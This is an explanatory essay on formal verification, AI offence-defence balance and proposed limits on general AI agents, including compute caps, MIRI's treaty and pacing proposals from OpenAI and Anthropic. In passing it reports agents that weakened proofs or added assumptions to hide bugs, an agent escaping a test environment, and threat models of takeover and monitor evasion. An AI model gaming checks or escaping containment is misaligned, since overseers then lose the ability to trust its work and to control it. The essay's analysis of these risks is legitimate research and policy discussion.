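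Each of the proposed components would protect many other pieces of software. Examples include a server for remote logins, a server for encrypted web connections, and a system that confines AI agents to the files and tools their owners have granted them. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, Dalrymple said his leading hypothesis for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems, radar and air traffic control. Sites in these systems used to communicate over dedicated wires, but many of these links now run over the internet. A small verified device at each end could protect the link without anyone replacing the machinery behind it. The 2026 call asks for components that engineers can add to old infrastructure, but the firewall is not among its six detailed examples.

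ARIA requires the teams to publish all their specifications and proofs. This lets outsiders check them and other countries build on them, so the benefits would also reach developers who keep racing. In Dalrymple's game, sharing defences this widely can weaken a developer's reason to stop racing.

### Where the proofs stop

The known bugs in verified systems are mostly in code and assumptions that the proofs do not cover. In 2011, John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, reported 325 bugs in C compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code. A few were in CompCert, a verified compiler, in a part its proof did not cover and in its description of the hardware. Six processor-years of testing found no case in which the proved part produced wrong code. The seL4 project similarly reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but small defects in every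 kind of unverified code and assumption around it, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. Defenders of verification reply that engineers can extend a proof to cover such gaps, as CompCert's developers did. In the meantime, engineers can use the list of assumptions to decide where to test, but a capable attacker can also use it to decide where to look for flaws.

Hardware is the hardest gap to close. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the standard mathematical model of RISC-V, an open processor design. In the model, when one processor core had just withdrawn access to memory, another core could restore it. A proof that relies on a faulty model may not hold on the actual chip. Many software proofs also omit side channels, through which a processor reveals secrets indirectly, such as by how long a calculation takes. Ho and colleagues exclude them, and SymCrypt's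 developers use automated tests to look for such leaks instead.

Defenders respond by extending the proof to the chip itself. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports that one researcher with a group of AI agents went from application code to a RISC-V processor design, ready for manufacture, in five weeks. This suggests that verified chips could become affordable much sooner than the history of seL4 would imply, but it does not change the chips already in substations and pumping stations.

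A correct proof can also establish the wrong property. Late in the xv6 project, the two researchers learned that their theorem about recovering files after a crash proved nothing useful, because it assumed that the computer started each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, leaving nothing to recover. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that they had not read in full. Another agent, asked to prove a function correct when it contained a bug, changed the code and added an assumption that hid the bug. Ho and colleagues likewise saw models try to "cheat" by weakening the statement they had to prove.

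To check verified software, people can concentrate on the specification, which is much smaller than the proof. Researchers copied encryption standards into Lean nearly line by line, ran the result on official test cases, and proved general facts about it, such as that decryption reverses encryption. This works well when experts have already agreed on a standard. For a regional power grid, someone would first have to write down which combinations of commands are dangerous, and the operators may disagree or not know.

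Infrastructure must also keep running, and some proofs do not guarantee that. The xv6 theorem limits what the computer may print on its screen but does not require it to print anything, so a machine that froze forever would satisfy it. An attacker may want to freeze a power grid's computers. seL4's proofs go further in some configurations, showing that one program cannot block another's access to resources.

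Old equipment delays the adoption of verified software, however good the proofs are. ARIA cites outdated code and the need for constant operation as the main difficulties in changing critical infrastructure. The usual solution is to surround the old software with verified software. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its existing multi-drone mission software unmodified inside a protected compartment on seL4, though only in a simulation connected to real hardware. Such a barrier controls the traffic that passes through it but cannot remove an intruder who is already inside. DARPA says that Volt Typhoon, a China-sponsored hacking group, has gained access to American telecommunications and utility networks, where it uses the networks' own tools.

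A verified limit on the machinery could help even then. In the last phase of HACMS, researchers gave the helicopter a verified program that overrode all other software if the aircraft tried to leave a set area. The program worked even when a disloyal maintenance worker had loaded malware. A similar program could stop a pump from exceeding a safe pressure, no matter who sent the command.

### Which systems, and by when

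Verification will benefit encryption libraries first. Microsoft has verified SymCrypt code that is in use, and the SymCrypt team plans to ship verified versions of two important algorithms in compiled form. Small kernels that separate critical programs from untrusted ones have existed since 2009, and AI now makes them easier to adapt. Proofs can remove most of the coding errors that attackers exploit in these components today.

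Verified firewalls and remote-access servers for utilities are probably next. ARIA's teams have until the end of November 2027 to build and test theirs, and operators would then have to approve and install them, so widespread use before 2028 seems unlikely. AI can shorten the programming but has much less effect on how soon a utility can shut down a plant to install a new device. Purchasing rules might speed up adoption.

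Nobody has yet verified a complete control system of a million lines, which would be about 60 times the size of the verified SymCrypt code. Most such systems also have no published standard for how they should behave. The cost of the proofs no longer rules out verifying one, but writing the specifications could take many years. Until then, the realistic goal for a power or water network is to contain attacks, so that an attacker might disable one component but would find it much harder to spread to the rest or push machinery past its physical limits.

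Even if verified software worked perfectly, much of today's cybercrime would continue. ARIA estimates that attacks on software alone, without phishing, other deception or tampering with suppliers, account for only 30 to 40 percent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

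## What dangers would remain if software could not be hacked?

If every computer in the world ran verified software that nobody could break into, an unverified general agent could no longer copy itself onto other people's servers, empty bank accounts or seize the controls of a power station. It could still rent servers, earn money, write to people and hire them, and so could anyone using it as a tool.

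Perfect software would also make such an agent harder to stop, because defenders could not hack into the data centre where it runs. They would have to persuade the owner to switch it off, or persuade the government of the country where the data centre is located to force the owner to do so.

### Engineered disease

A person who wants to start an epidemic needs knowledge, materials and laboratory skill, and AI can supply much of the knowledge. In 2025, Anthropic activated its "AI Safety Level 3" safeguards as a precaution. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this level as covering systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), agreed on by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that AI has overtaken PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge useful for biological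 and chemical misuse, and that people can consistently get around the safeguards. Models that anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best, and nobody can recall them after release. High test scores do not show that a beginner could make a weapon, so the contributors also want studies of how much AI helps people who try.

Verified AI could help most at the point where a design becomes a physical substance. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the pathogens are on a fixed list, this is mostly a software problem, because the proof only has to show that the machine checks every order against the list and rejects matches. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious system that would assess any sequence, including new ones, and keep the risk of harmful use below a set bound. This would require a world model of how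 molecular structure causes disease, which nobody has. Either check works only on machines that have it, so Casper and Mindermann call for screening across the global supply chain.

Other defences require neither proofs nor advance knowledge of the pathogen. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, estimates their combined effect in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). The essay responds to a well-known scenario in which an AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with quietly spreading diseases. Buterin suggests that filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light could cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid notice of infection by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, and Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20. He concludes that no existing airborne disease, not even measles, could then spread.

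That conclusion holds only at the upper end of his range. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so a reduction by a factor of 10 would leave each patient infecting more than one other person. The conclusion depends just as much on wide adoption. If better air reached only the places where half of infections happen, it would reduce transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4, and the total reduction would fall from a factor of 18 to about 7. An attacker could also design a disease to spread more easily than measles.

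### Persuasion and force

An agent that cannot hack a system can try to recruit the people who run it. Verified software can establish who sent a message and whether anyone altered it, but a genuine message can still mislead the person who reads it.

Nobody knows how to specify manipulation precisely enough for a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a simpler requirement, that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the listener's circumstances, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A proof about a power grid can cover everything customers might do, because they can only switch on so many kettles at once. Covering every possible reaction works badly for persuasion, because some imaginable listener would do something terrible after hearing almost any message, so almost no message would pass.

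Buterin's remedy is an AI adviser that runs on the user's own device and is loyal to the user. An early example is a Taiwanese phone app that checks links and rumours in messages. He accepts that getting everyone to adopt such an adviser quickly would be very difficult, and would start with politicians, civil servants and programmers, whose decisions matter most. But the adviser could itself mislead its user, and people would have to trust it without a proof.

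Verified software is more useful against physical attack. Engineers routinely specify that a drone must avoid collisions or stay inside a set area, and in DARPA's helicopter tests such a limit held even when the aircraft carried malware. If every vehicle and weapon had verified limits, an agent could not turn them against their owners. It could still buy or build machines without limits, or persuade an officer to order an attack. Defenders would then have to intercept the machines. Engineers might prove that an interceptor can hit any target below a certain speed, but the attacker could build a machine that flies faster than that.

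### Displacement without an attack

General agents could also come to control much of the economy without attacking anyone. Companies might let them make more and more decisions because they are cheaper than people, and armed forces might do so because they react faster. Casper and Mindermann call the possible result gradual disempowerment, and think it is unclear whether institutions will adapt quickly enough.

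A safety specification that looks for harm to individual people, like Dalrymple's example, would probably miss harm that builds up across many firms. A firm that lets an agent handle its purchasing would usually pass, even if thousands of others had already done the same, but together these firms might leave people with little control over the economy.

The speed of AI growth also matters. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that if all AIs grow exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, the leader's advantage widens. Suppose each side's growth is proportional to the square of its capability, and the leader starts 10 percent ahead. The leader is 1.8 times as capable as the follower when the follower has grown fivefold, and 11 times as capable when the follower has grown tenfold. A state or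 company with such a lead might be able to get its way without attacking anyone.

Verified AI could help by taking over profitable work from unverified agents, so that they earn less. To do this, it would have to be nearly as good as they are, whereas ARIA's original plan required it to provide only 5 percent of their value.

### Can anyone prove a claim about the physical world?

Some engineers doubt the approach because proofs apply to symbols, while the dangers are physical. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its builders used a formal tool to check the design of its landing computer for bugs. The check did not cover a failed transistor, the parachute or the Martian wind, and software accounts for only a minor part of the risk of a Mars mission. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal methods, but nobody sells a car with a proof that it will not crash. The sceptics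 argue that such proofs would be so valuable that someone would already be selling them if they were practical.

Biology is harder still. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared asking for proofs about biology to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists do not know what much of our RNA does.

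Sceptics are right that proofs cannot rule out every catastrophe, though some advocates have written as if they could. Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for a bound on the chance of harm, and they cite how theory made bridges safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the modern rate is below 0.4 percent per decade. A sceptic can accept these figures and still call them estimates, because engineers learned from collapses how far to trust their theory. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* notes that developers of potentially catastrophic technologies cannot safely learn by releasing early versions and watching what goes wrong.

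Designers can sometimes avoid modeling the human body. A DNA synthesizer could be restricted to a list of sequences that experts already consider harmless, and the proof would then only have to cover the comparison with the list. But researchers constantly need new sequences, and somebody would have to judge their requests. Dalrymple and colleagues want their system to accept beneficial sequences as well as reject dangerous ones, and doing both for new sequences would again require a model of disease.

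Defenders of the approach also reply that the lack of such proofs today is weak evidence against it, because proofs were too expensive to produce until recently. This is a good answer for software, and perhaps for simple machines. For biology, the main obstacle is that we don't know enough about how bodies work. AI can speed up research on this, but laboratories would still have to do the experiments.

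### Why well-behaved AI may not be enough

If proofs cannot cover these dangers, people might rely on powerful AI that does what its owners intend. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubted that such AI could defend the world against out-of-control AI. Attack can be easier than defence, and defenders keep to laws and norms that an out-of-control AI can ignore.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, which cites Byrnes, works out a similar argument in detail. It offers speculative estimates of the present balance in several domains:

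| Domain | Balance today | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours attack | Whether defenders detect new pathogens faster than attackers make them |
| Software | Moderately favours attack | How far verification can scale |
| Mass persuasion | Unclear, perhaps favours attack | Whether true claims win out |
| Persuading individuals | Unclear | Whether AI can overcome firm convictions |
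| Physical attack | Depends on the situation | Speed of sensors and purchasing; new weapons |
| Economic power | Uncertain | How much of the economy an AI needs before people lose control |

By these estimates, perfect software would barely affect the most dangerous domain. This matters because if an attacker can win in one domain, and that domain is enough to take over, defences in the other domains do not help. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the single domain theorem.

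Within one domain, several imperfect layers of defence can together stop most attacks. For example, if three independent layers each stop 70 percent of attacks, fewer than 3 percent get through. But an attacker who tries once in each of four domains with this protection would succeed in at least one about 10 percent of the time. After ten such rounds, the chance of at least one success would be about two-thirds.

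The law also puts defenders at a disadvantage. A defensive AI belongs to people whom courts can hold responsible, so it cannot legally spread to other people's computers or spend stolen money. Like a vaccine that passes from person to person, a defensive AI that spread itself might work quickly, but it would also reach people who never agreed to it. Perhaps only the police could legally shut down a rogue agent on a private computer without the owner's consent, and only in their own country. An agent that gains power without breaking any law would be even harder to stop, and its owner might want it to succeed.

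Governments could relax these rules for defensive AI, though an AI with such powers could itself become a danger. Defenders also have advantages, including money, staff, public trust and the help of the authorities. For these reasons, *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls the balance uncertain rather than predicting that attackers will win. It warns that humanity might face an existential threat even after researchers learn to make AI do what its owners intend.

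Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, goes further and hopes that governments with controllable general AI will declare a global moratorium, use that AI to enforce it, and share the benefits to win others over. Herd notes that Byrnes reached similar conclusions through somewhat different reasoning. In a comment on *Six thoughts on AI safety*, a reader places the burden of proof on optimists, who must expect aligned AI to find a defence against every dangerous technology in time.

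### The case for defence

Buterin (2025) believes that people can shift the balance toward defence. *d/acc* describes a programme of "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It would speed up technologies that make defence easier, choosing ones that do not give more power to a central authority, because that authority may itself become the danger.

His main reply to the pessimists is that defenders will have advanced AI too. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters. This works only if nobody gets very far ahead, so he wants capable AI spread widely. It also requires local control over physical security, a public that still wants to defend itself, and defences that the attacker cannot hack. Perfect software would supply only the last of these.

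Buterin also points out that an unreliable defence can still work. An AI that already holds a powerful position has much to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it. In the arithmetic above, such an AI might never make the first attempt. Deterrence would be less effective against terrorists who accept their own destruction, or against a model that expects its developer to replace it within months and so must act soon or lose the chance.

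The Singapore contributors took a related position in 2026, when they made societal resilience a fourth main area of research, beside risk assessment, safe development and control. They did so because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They recommend preparing for biological, chemical and cyber threats, building AI specialized for defence, and sharing incident reports, as competing aircraft makers do with accident data. They also concede that it is hard to prepare for unknown incidents and that societies get few chances to practise.

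Buterin and the Singapore contributors want other measures in addition to defence. Buterin would begin with legal liability, including for owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If he became convinced that something stronger was needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. In one version, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission each week. The permission would apply to every chip or none, which would make it harder to exempt armies. He calls both liability and the ability to cut computing power stopgaps, since a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. In July 2025 he still favoured slowing superintelligence, probably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and warned that military developers would try to escape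 it. Casper and Mindermann want researchers to define red lines for AI that speeds up its own development, and to develop hardware monitoring that could verify compliance with international agreements.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing and emphasis. Buterin expects powerful AI to arrive later than in the scenario he was answering, and acknowledges that his arguments are stronger the later it arrives. If it arrives within a few years, there may be no time to refit the world's buildings, and the limits he treats as a fallback would be needed much sooner.

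### Defence and the motive to race

Companies might keep racing to release better agents even if a defence prevented every catastrophe. If clean air and rapid tests made engineered epidemics impossible, a company would still earn more by releasing a better agent before its rivals, and it would have one less disaster to fear. Defences that protect everyone can even make racing more attractive, as the extended version of Dalrymple's game showed.

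Verified AI does not remove the profit motive either. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software tools but considers them uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI. Companies also do not always adopt the safety measures that already exist. Casper and Mindermann report that market incentives were not enough to prevent some prominent incidents of the past year, even though researchers had known for years how to mitigate incidents of those kinds.

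Defence could do more to weaken the military motive. States race partly because they fear what a rival's AI could do to them, and a country that could withstand an attack would have less reason to panic about being second. A system built to find and destroy threats abroad, though, would look like a weapon to neighbouring countries. Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves". But air filters and secure computers would not stop a state from falling far behind in wealth or weapons, and a government that expects the leader's advantage to keep growing would still have a strong reason to race.

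Restraints on new agents would have a different weakness, because governments could not recall the models that people have already downloaded. Even if every government signed a ban tomorrow, the world would still need defences against misuse of those models.

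## Which restraints on general AI agents have been proposed?

Proposals for limiting general AI agents range from national safety standards to a worldwide halt. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, argued for national standards in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, prefers a compute cap, a legal limit on the computation used to train or run AI, which he details in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* (2025). *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban certain capabilities for 20 years. MIRI's governance team wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Its draft treaty appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). In November 2026,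 OpenAI and Anthropic added their own proposals.

Several of these plans measure computing in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The computing used in a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a running system is measured in FLOP per second.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who must agree | First step | What would lift the limit | Place of verified AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
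| Tegmark | AI that nobody can show to be controllable | Each country separately, later the US and China together | National safety standards | A quantitative guarantee for the system in question | The permitted exception |
| Aguirre | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP; running above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | The US, then China and other chip-making countries | A pause requested by the US government | A decision by an international agency | Grounds for raising the cap |
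| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence and the capabilities that lead to it | Individual governments, then a treaty | National bans and licences | Stable institutions and a science that predicts capabilities | A possible basis for a licence |
| MIRI | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research towards superintelligence | The US and China, then nearly all states | Joint pledges and openness about large projects | Years of success in alignment research, and controls on misuse | None |
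| OpenAI | How capable AI becomes relative to people | The leading laboratories | A shared measure of progress | Evidence of enough safeguards at each step | None stated |
| Anthropic | How soon a new model can help build the next | US lawmakers | A voluntary 14-day wait | The end of each waiting period | None stated |

### Safety standards for tool AI

Tegmark defines tool AI as controllable AI that helps us accomplish specific goals. He would let companies build as much of it as they like if it meets national safety standards, which would be stricter for more dangerous products. General AI does not yet qualify because nobody knows how to control it. Its makers would have to wait, as a drug company must wait for its product to be approved.

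To win approval for general AI, companies would need to quantify its risk. Tegmark notes that the failure rate of jet engines is currently below one in a million per hour and the meltdown risk of nuclear reactors is below one in a million per year, and he wants a similar guarantee for general AI. The standards would apply to development as well as release, as they do for laboratory work that could start a pandemic. His rules would therefore allow general AI only if it is guaranteed safe, and the profits from such AI would give companies a reason to work on the guarantees.

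The plan doesn't require a treaty at the start. Countries already regulate drugs and aircraft for their own benefit, and their regulators later found it useful to share what they had learned. Tegmark expects AI regulation to develop the same way, along the lines of *A Narrow Path*. Once the United States and China each had standards, they would have a reason to harmonize them and press other countries to follow.

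But a country loses nothing by banning an unsafe drug that a rival permits, whereas it may fall behind if it holds back general AI. Tegmark answers that this is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes. A government would have to be very sure of this to hold back alone. In Dalrymple's game, with the other published numbers unchanged, the accident risk of mainstream AI must be above about 93 percent for holding back to be the best choice whatever the rival does. A government that thinks the risk is lower would first want some assurance that its rival will hold back too. Tegmark expects coordination to follow the standards, but it might therefore have to come before them.

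### A cap on computing power

Aguirre calls his plan a "gate closure". The training cap would prevent developers from training the largest new models, and the running cap would limit how much work a finished system could do at once. The running cap corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, common Nvidia AI chips that each perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

The US government would begin by asking companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the cap. The request would cover every company based in the United States, doing business there or using chips made there. The government would urge other countries to do the same and warn that it might lift the pause if they refused. Within about a year, it would require developers to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and require chip makers to build in controls so that large clusters need regular permission to keep computing. The United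 States, China and any other country able to make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The opening pause could not last long without China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. This makes the threat to lift the pause believable, but it also leaves little time for negotiation.

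Below the cap, Aguirre sorts AI by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is strong only in autonomy, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is strong only in intelligence. Developers could train either without permission. They would need approval before training a system strong in all three, a category that covers most of what people fear in general agents. Before releasing such a system, they would have to present a safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stays below an authorized level. The kind of proof ARIA wanted could form part of that case.

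An individual developer could not exceed the cap by proving its system safe. The international agency would have to raise the cap for everyone, which Aguirre suggests it might do once safety can be provably guaranteed. The agency could also lower the cap as better algorithms achieved more with the same amount of computation.

### Bans on particular capabilities

A cap on computing may stop harmless projects and miss dangerous ones, because the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a system can do. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes restricting capabilities directly. It would prohibit AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of its environment, and "unbounded" AI, whose capabilities its developers cannot reliably predict before running it. It would also limit how generally intelligent any system may become.

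Governments would first adopt these rules at home and license large training runs and data centres. A treaty and an international oversight system would follow. The first phase is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. After that, humanity would develop much more powerful AI only if it had stable institutions and a science of intelligence good enough to keep that AI under control.

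Verified AI fits the ban on unbounded systems fairly well, since both require developers to establish limits in advance, but the limits are different. A proof that a grid controller will probably not hurt anyone does not show that it could never write malicious code. A regulator would need evidence about what the system can do as well as what it will do in its assigned role.

Such evidence is hard to get before training. Scher and colleagues argue that researchers have no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. They conclude that a safe limit must be conservative, so they return to limiting computing power and set the limit very low.

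### A halt led by the United States and China

MIRI's draft would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times MIRI's limit. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds a limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training that turns a basic model into a useful assistant or agent. Developers would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the treaty's technical body could pause a run if its findings were alarming.

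Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside monitored facilities. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s running nonstop at full speed would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so breaking the rule with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be slow.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over six years. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computing by a factor of about seven.

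For this reason, the draft also limits research on more efficient AI chips, training spread across many sites, and methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computing it needs. Researchers could still work on medical diagnosis, scientific discovery, industrial automation and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about restricting research but see no other way to keep the limit on training effective.

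The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides unanimously and could later admit others. MIRI does not expect them to sign all this at once. It suggests they begin by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each starts tracking its own chips. They would then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would agree on binding limits and bring in other countries only after testing ways to check compliance.

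The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions for ending it open but suggest several:

- a strong field of alignment research with a record of success over several years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a single, globally monitored project to build more advanced AI with due caution.

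World leaders might also demand progress on unemployment and concentrated power. A state could leave earlier with 12 months' notice, but the other parties could act during that time to make sure it did not keep the means to pursue superintelligence.

Verified AI has no role in these conditions. Proving that a system is safe would not allow anyone to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, and the exempt applications are exempt because they are narrow. In 2017, MIRI expected task-directed AI to end the acute risk period, whereas its 2025 draft relies on restraint to prevent disaster while researchers solve alignment.

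The draft focuses on new training and lets people keep running existing models, because Scher and colleagues hoped to stop AI before it could automate much of AI research. Once such a system exists, they write, governments must also control how people run it. Events may already have weakened the assumption that AI can be stopped before that point. Anthropic's proposal of November 2026 concerns using its newest models to automate AI research. A treaty signed now would probably need something like Aguirre's limit on running models, which would require more intrusive checks.

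### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

By October 2026, the AI industry was seriously discussing limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) described the debate at The Curve, a Berkeley conference of laboratory executives, officials and campaigners. He attributed the new urgency partly to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

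OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommended that developers compare how well their models predict text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to assign a probability to each possible next piece of text. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

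A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one in five would have a perplexity of 5. Better models have lower perplexity. Laboratories would agree on a series of perplexity scores and promise not to go below each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). They propose limits on superintelligence that are set relative to human ability and could loosen as safety measures improve and people become more capable. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI also said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause had weakened its competitive position. As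 Constantin points out, the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but he found three faults with this one. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. The difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

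Kaplan also objects that a developer could change its training to make the score look worse without making the model weaker, and that companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. He wants laboratories to track the capabilities of fully trained models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Aguirre's cap would avoid the gap in Pachocki's measure because it counts all the computing behind a model, including later training and the training of any larger model it learned from.

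*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside each company, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. It also outlines a broader effort to pace development. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. That wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

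In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the voluntary wait almost laughably short. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop rather than just slow down. He supposes, optimistically by his own account, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six voluntary waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks. Six legally required waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which would be useful for safety research but much shorter than any of the long halts.

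Neither company asks for a mathematical proof. OpenAI would let laboratories pass a limit if they could show adequate safeguards, and Anthropic's waiting periods end whether or not anyone has produced a proof. A laboratory could offer a proof as evidence under either plan but would gain no exemption.

### Lost benefits

Amodei thinks that stopping AI is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because it would delay medical cures. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A 20-year halt could be fatal for people who are ill now.

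Tegmark replies that tool AI can deliver almost everything people want from AI, including new medicines, safer roads and cheaper energy. He thinks general AI would add too little to justify the danger, and that it would be worth waiting another couple of decades for it. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up real benefits, but point out that people could keep using existing models and developing narrow ones.

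Tegmark wrote this in 2024, and his main example of a tool was the protein research that had just won a Nobel Prize. General systems have since achieved more. Landymore mentions that AI wrote a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in November 2026. Mathematical results are unusually easy to check, so the proof does not show that medicine needs unrestrained agents, but it makes it harder to argue that general AI has little to add.

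Dalrymple's game can be used to estimate how good the tools would have to be. With his other published numbers, a 20-year halt remains a stag hunt only if the permitted AI earns at least about 23 percent of what unconstrained AI would. Below that, it is a prisoner's dilemma. If Tegmark is right about tools, they would easily exceed this threshold. That is less certain under a treaty as strict as MIRI's, which would also slow progress in the models and chips that many tools depend on.

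### Are tools safer than agents?

Critics doubt that calling a system a tool makes it safe. People can use a tool that designs molecules to make poisons as easily as medicines, and ordinary software can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent by feeding its answers back as new tasks. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that competition also favors agents, because a system that acts by itself is faster and more useful than one that waits for a person to approve each step.

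Tegmark acknowledges that tools carry risks and would use the safety standards to manage them. His definition of tool AI excludes any AI that people cannot control, which leaves the regulator with the difficulty of finding out whether a given system is controllable. Aguirre addresses the conversion of tools into agents more directly. He classes a system as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it carry out long tasks without supervision, even if its developer sells it as an assistant. Under that rule, many of today's language models would need approval as agents. The rule would still have to be written so that a court could apply it.

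### Concentrated power and authoritarian abuse

A halt would require powers to find chips, monitor training and question researchers, and a government could use these powers against its critics. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could veto any change to the rules, and other countries would have a vote only if those two countries admitted them. Altman and Brockman value competition between companies partly because it helps prevent a concentration of power.

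Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They would reduce these with narrow legal powers, shared control and transparency, and they note that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict nuclear research. Their main reply is that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology. This reply is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but weaker if superintelligence is far off, because the monitoring would begin immediately and might last for decades.

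Amodei worries that authoritarian states will build advanced AI first, so he wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. Tegmark criticizes an earlier version of this strategy, in which democracies would scale up quickly to gain a lead and then offer to share the benefits. He argues that this would make China race too, and that both sides would cut corners on safety. As a commenter on Tegmark's essay points out, the two men disagree about whether loss of control over AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule.

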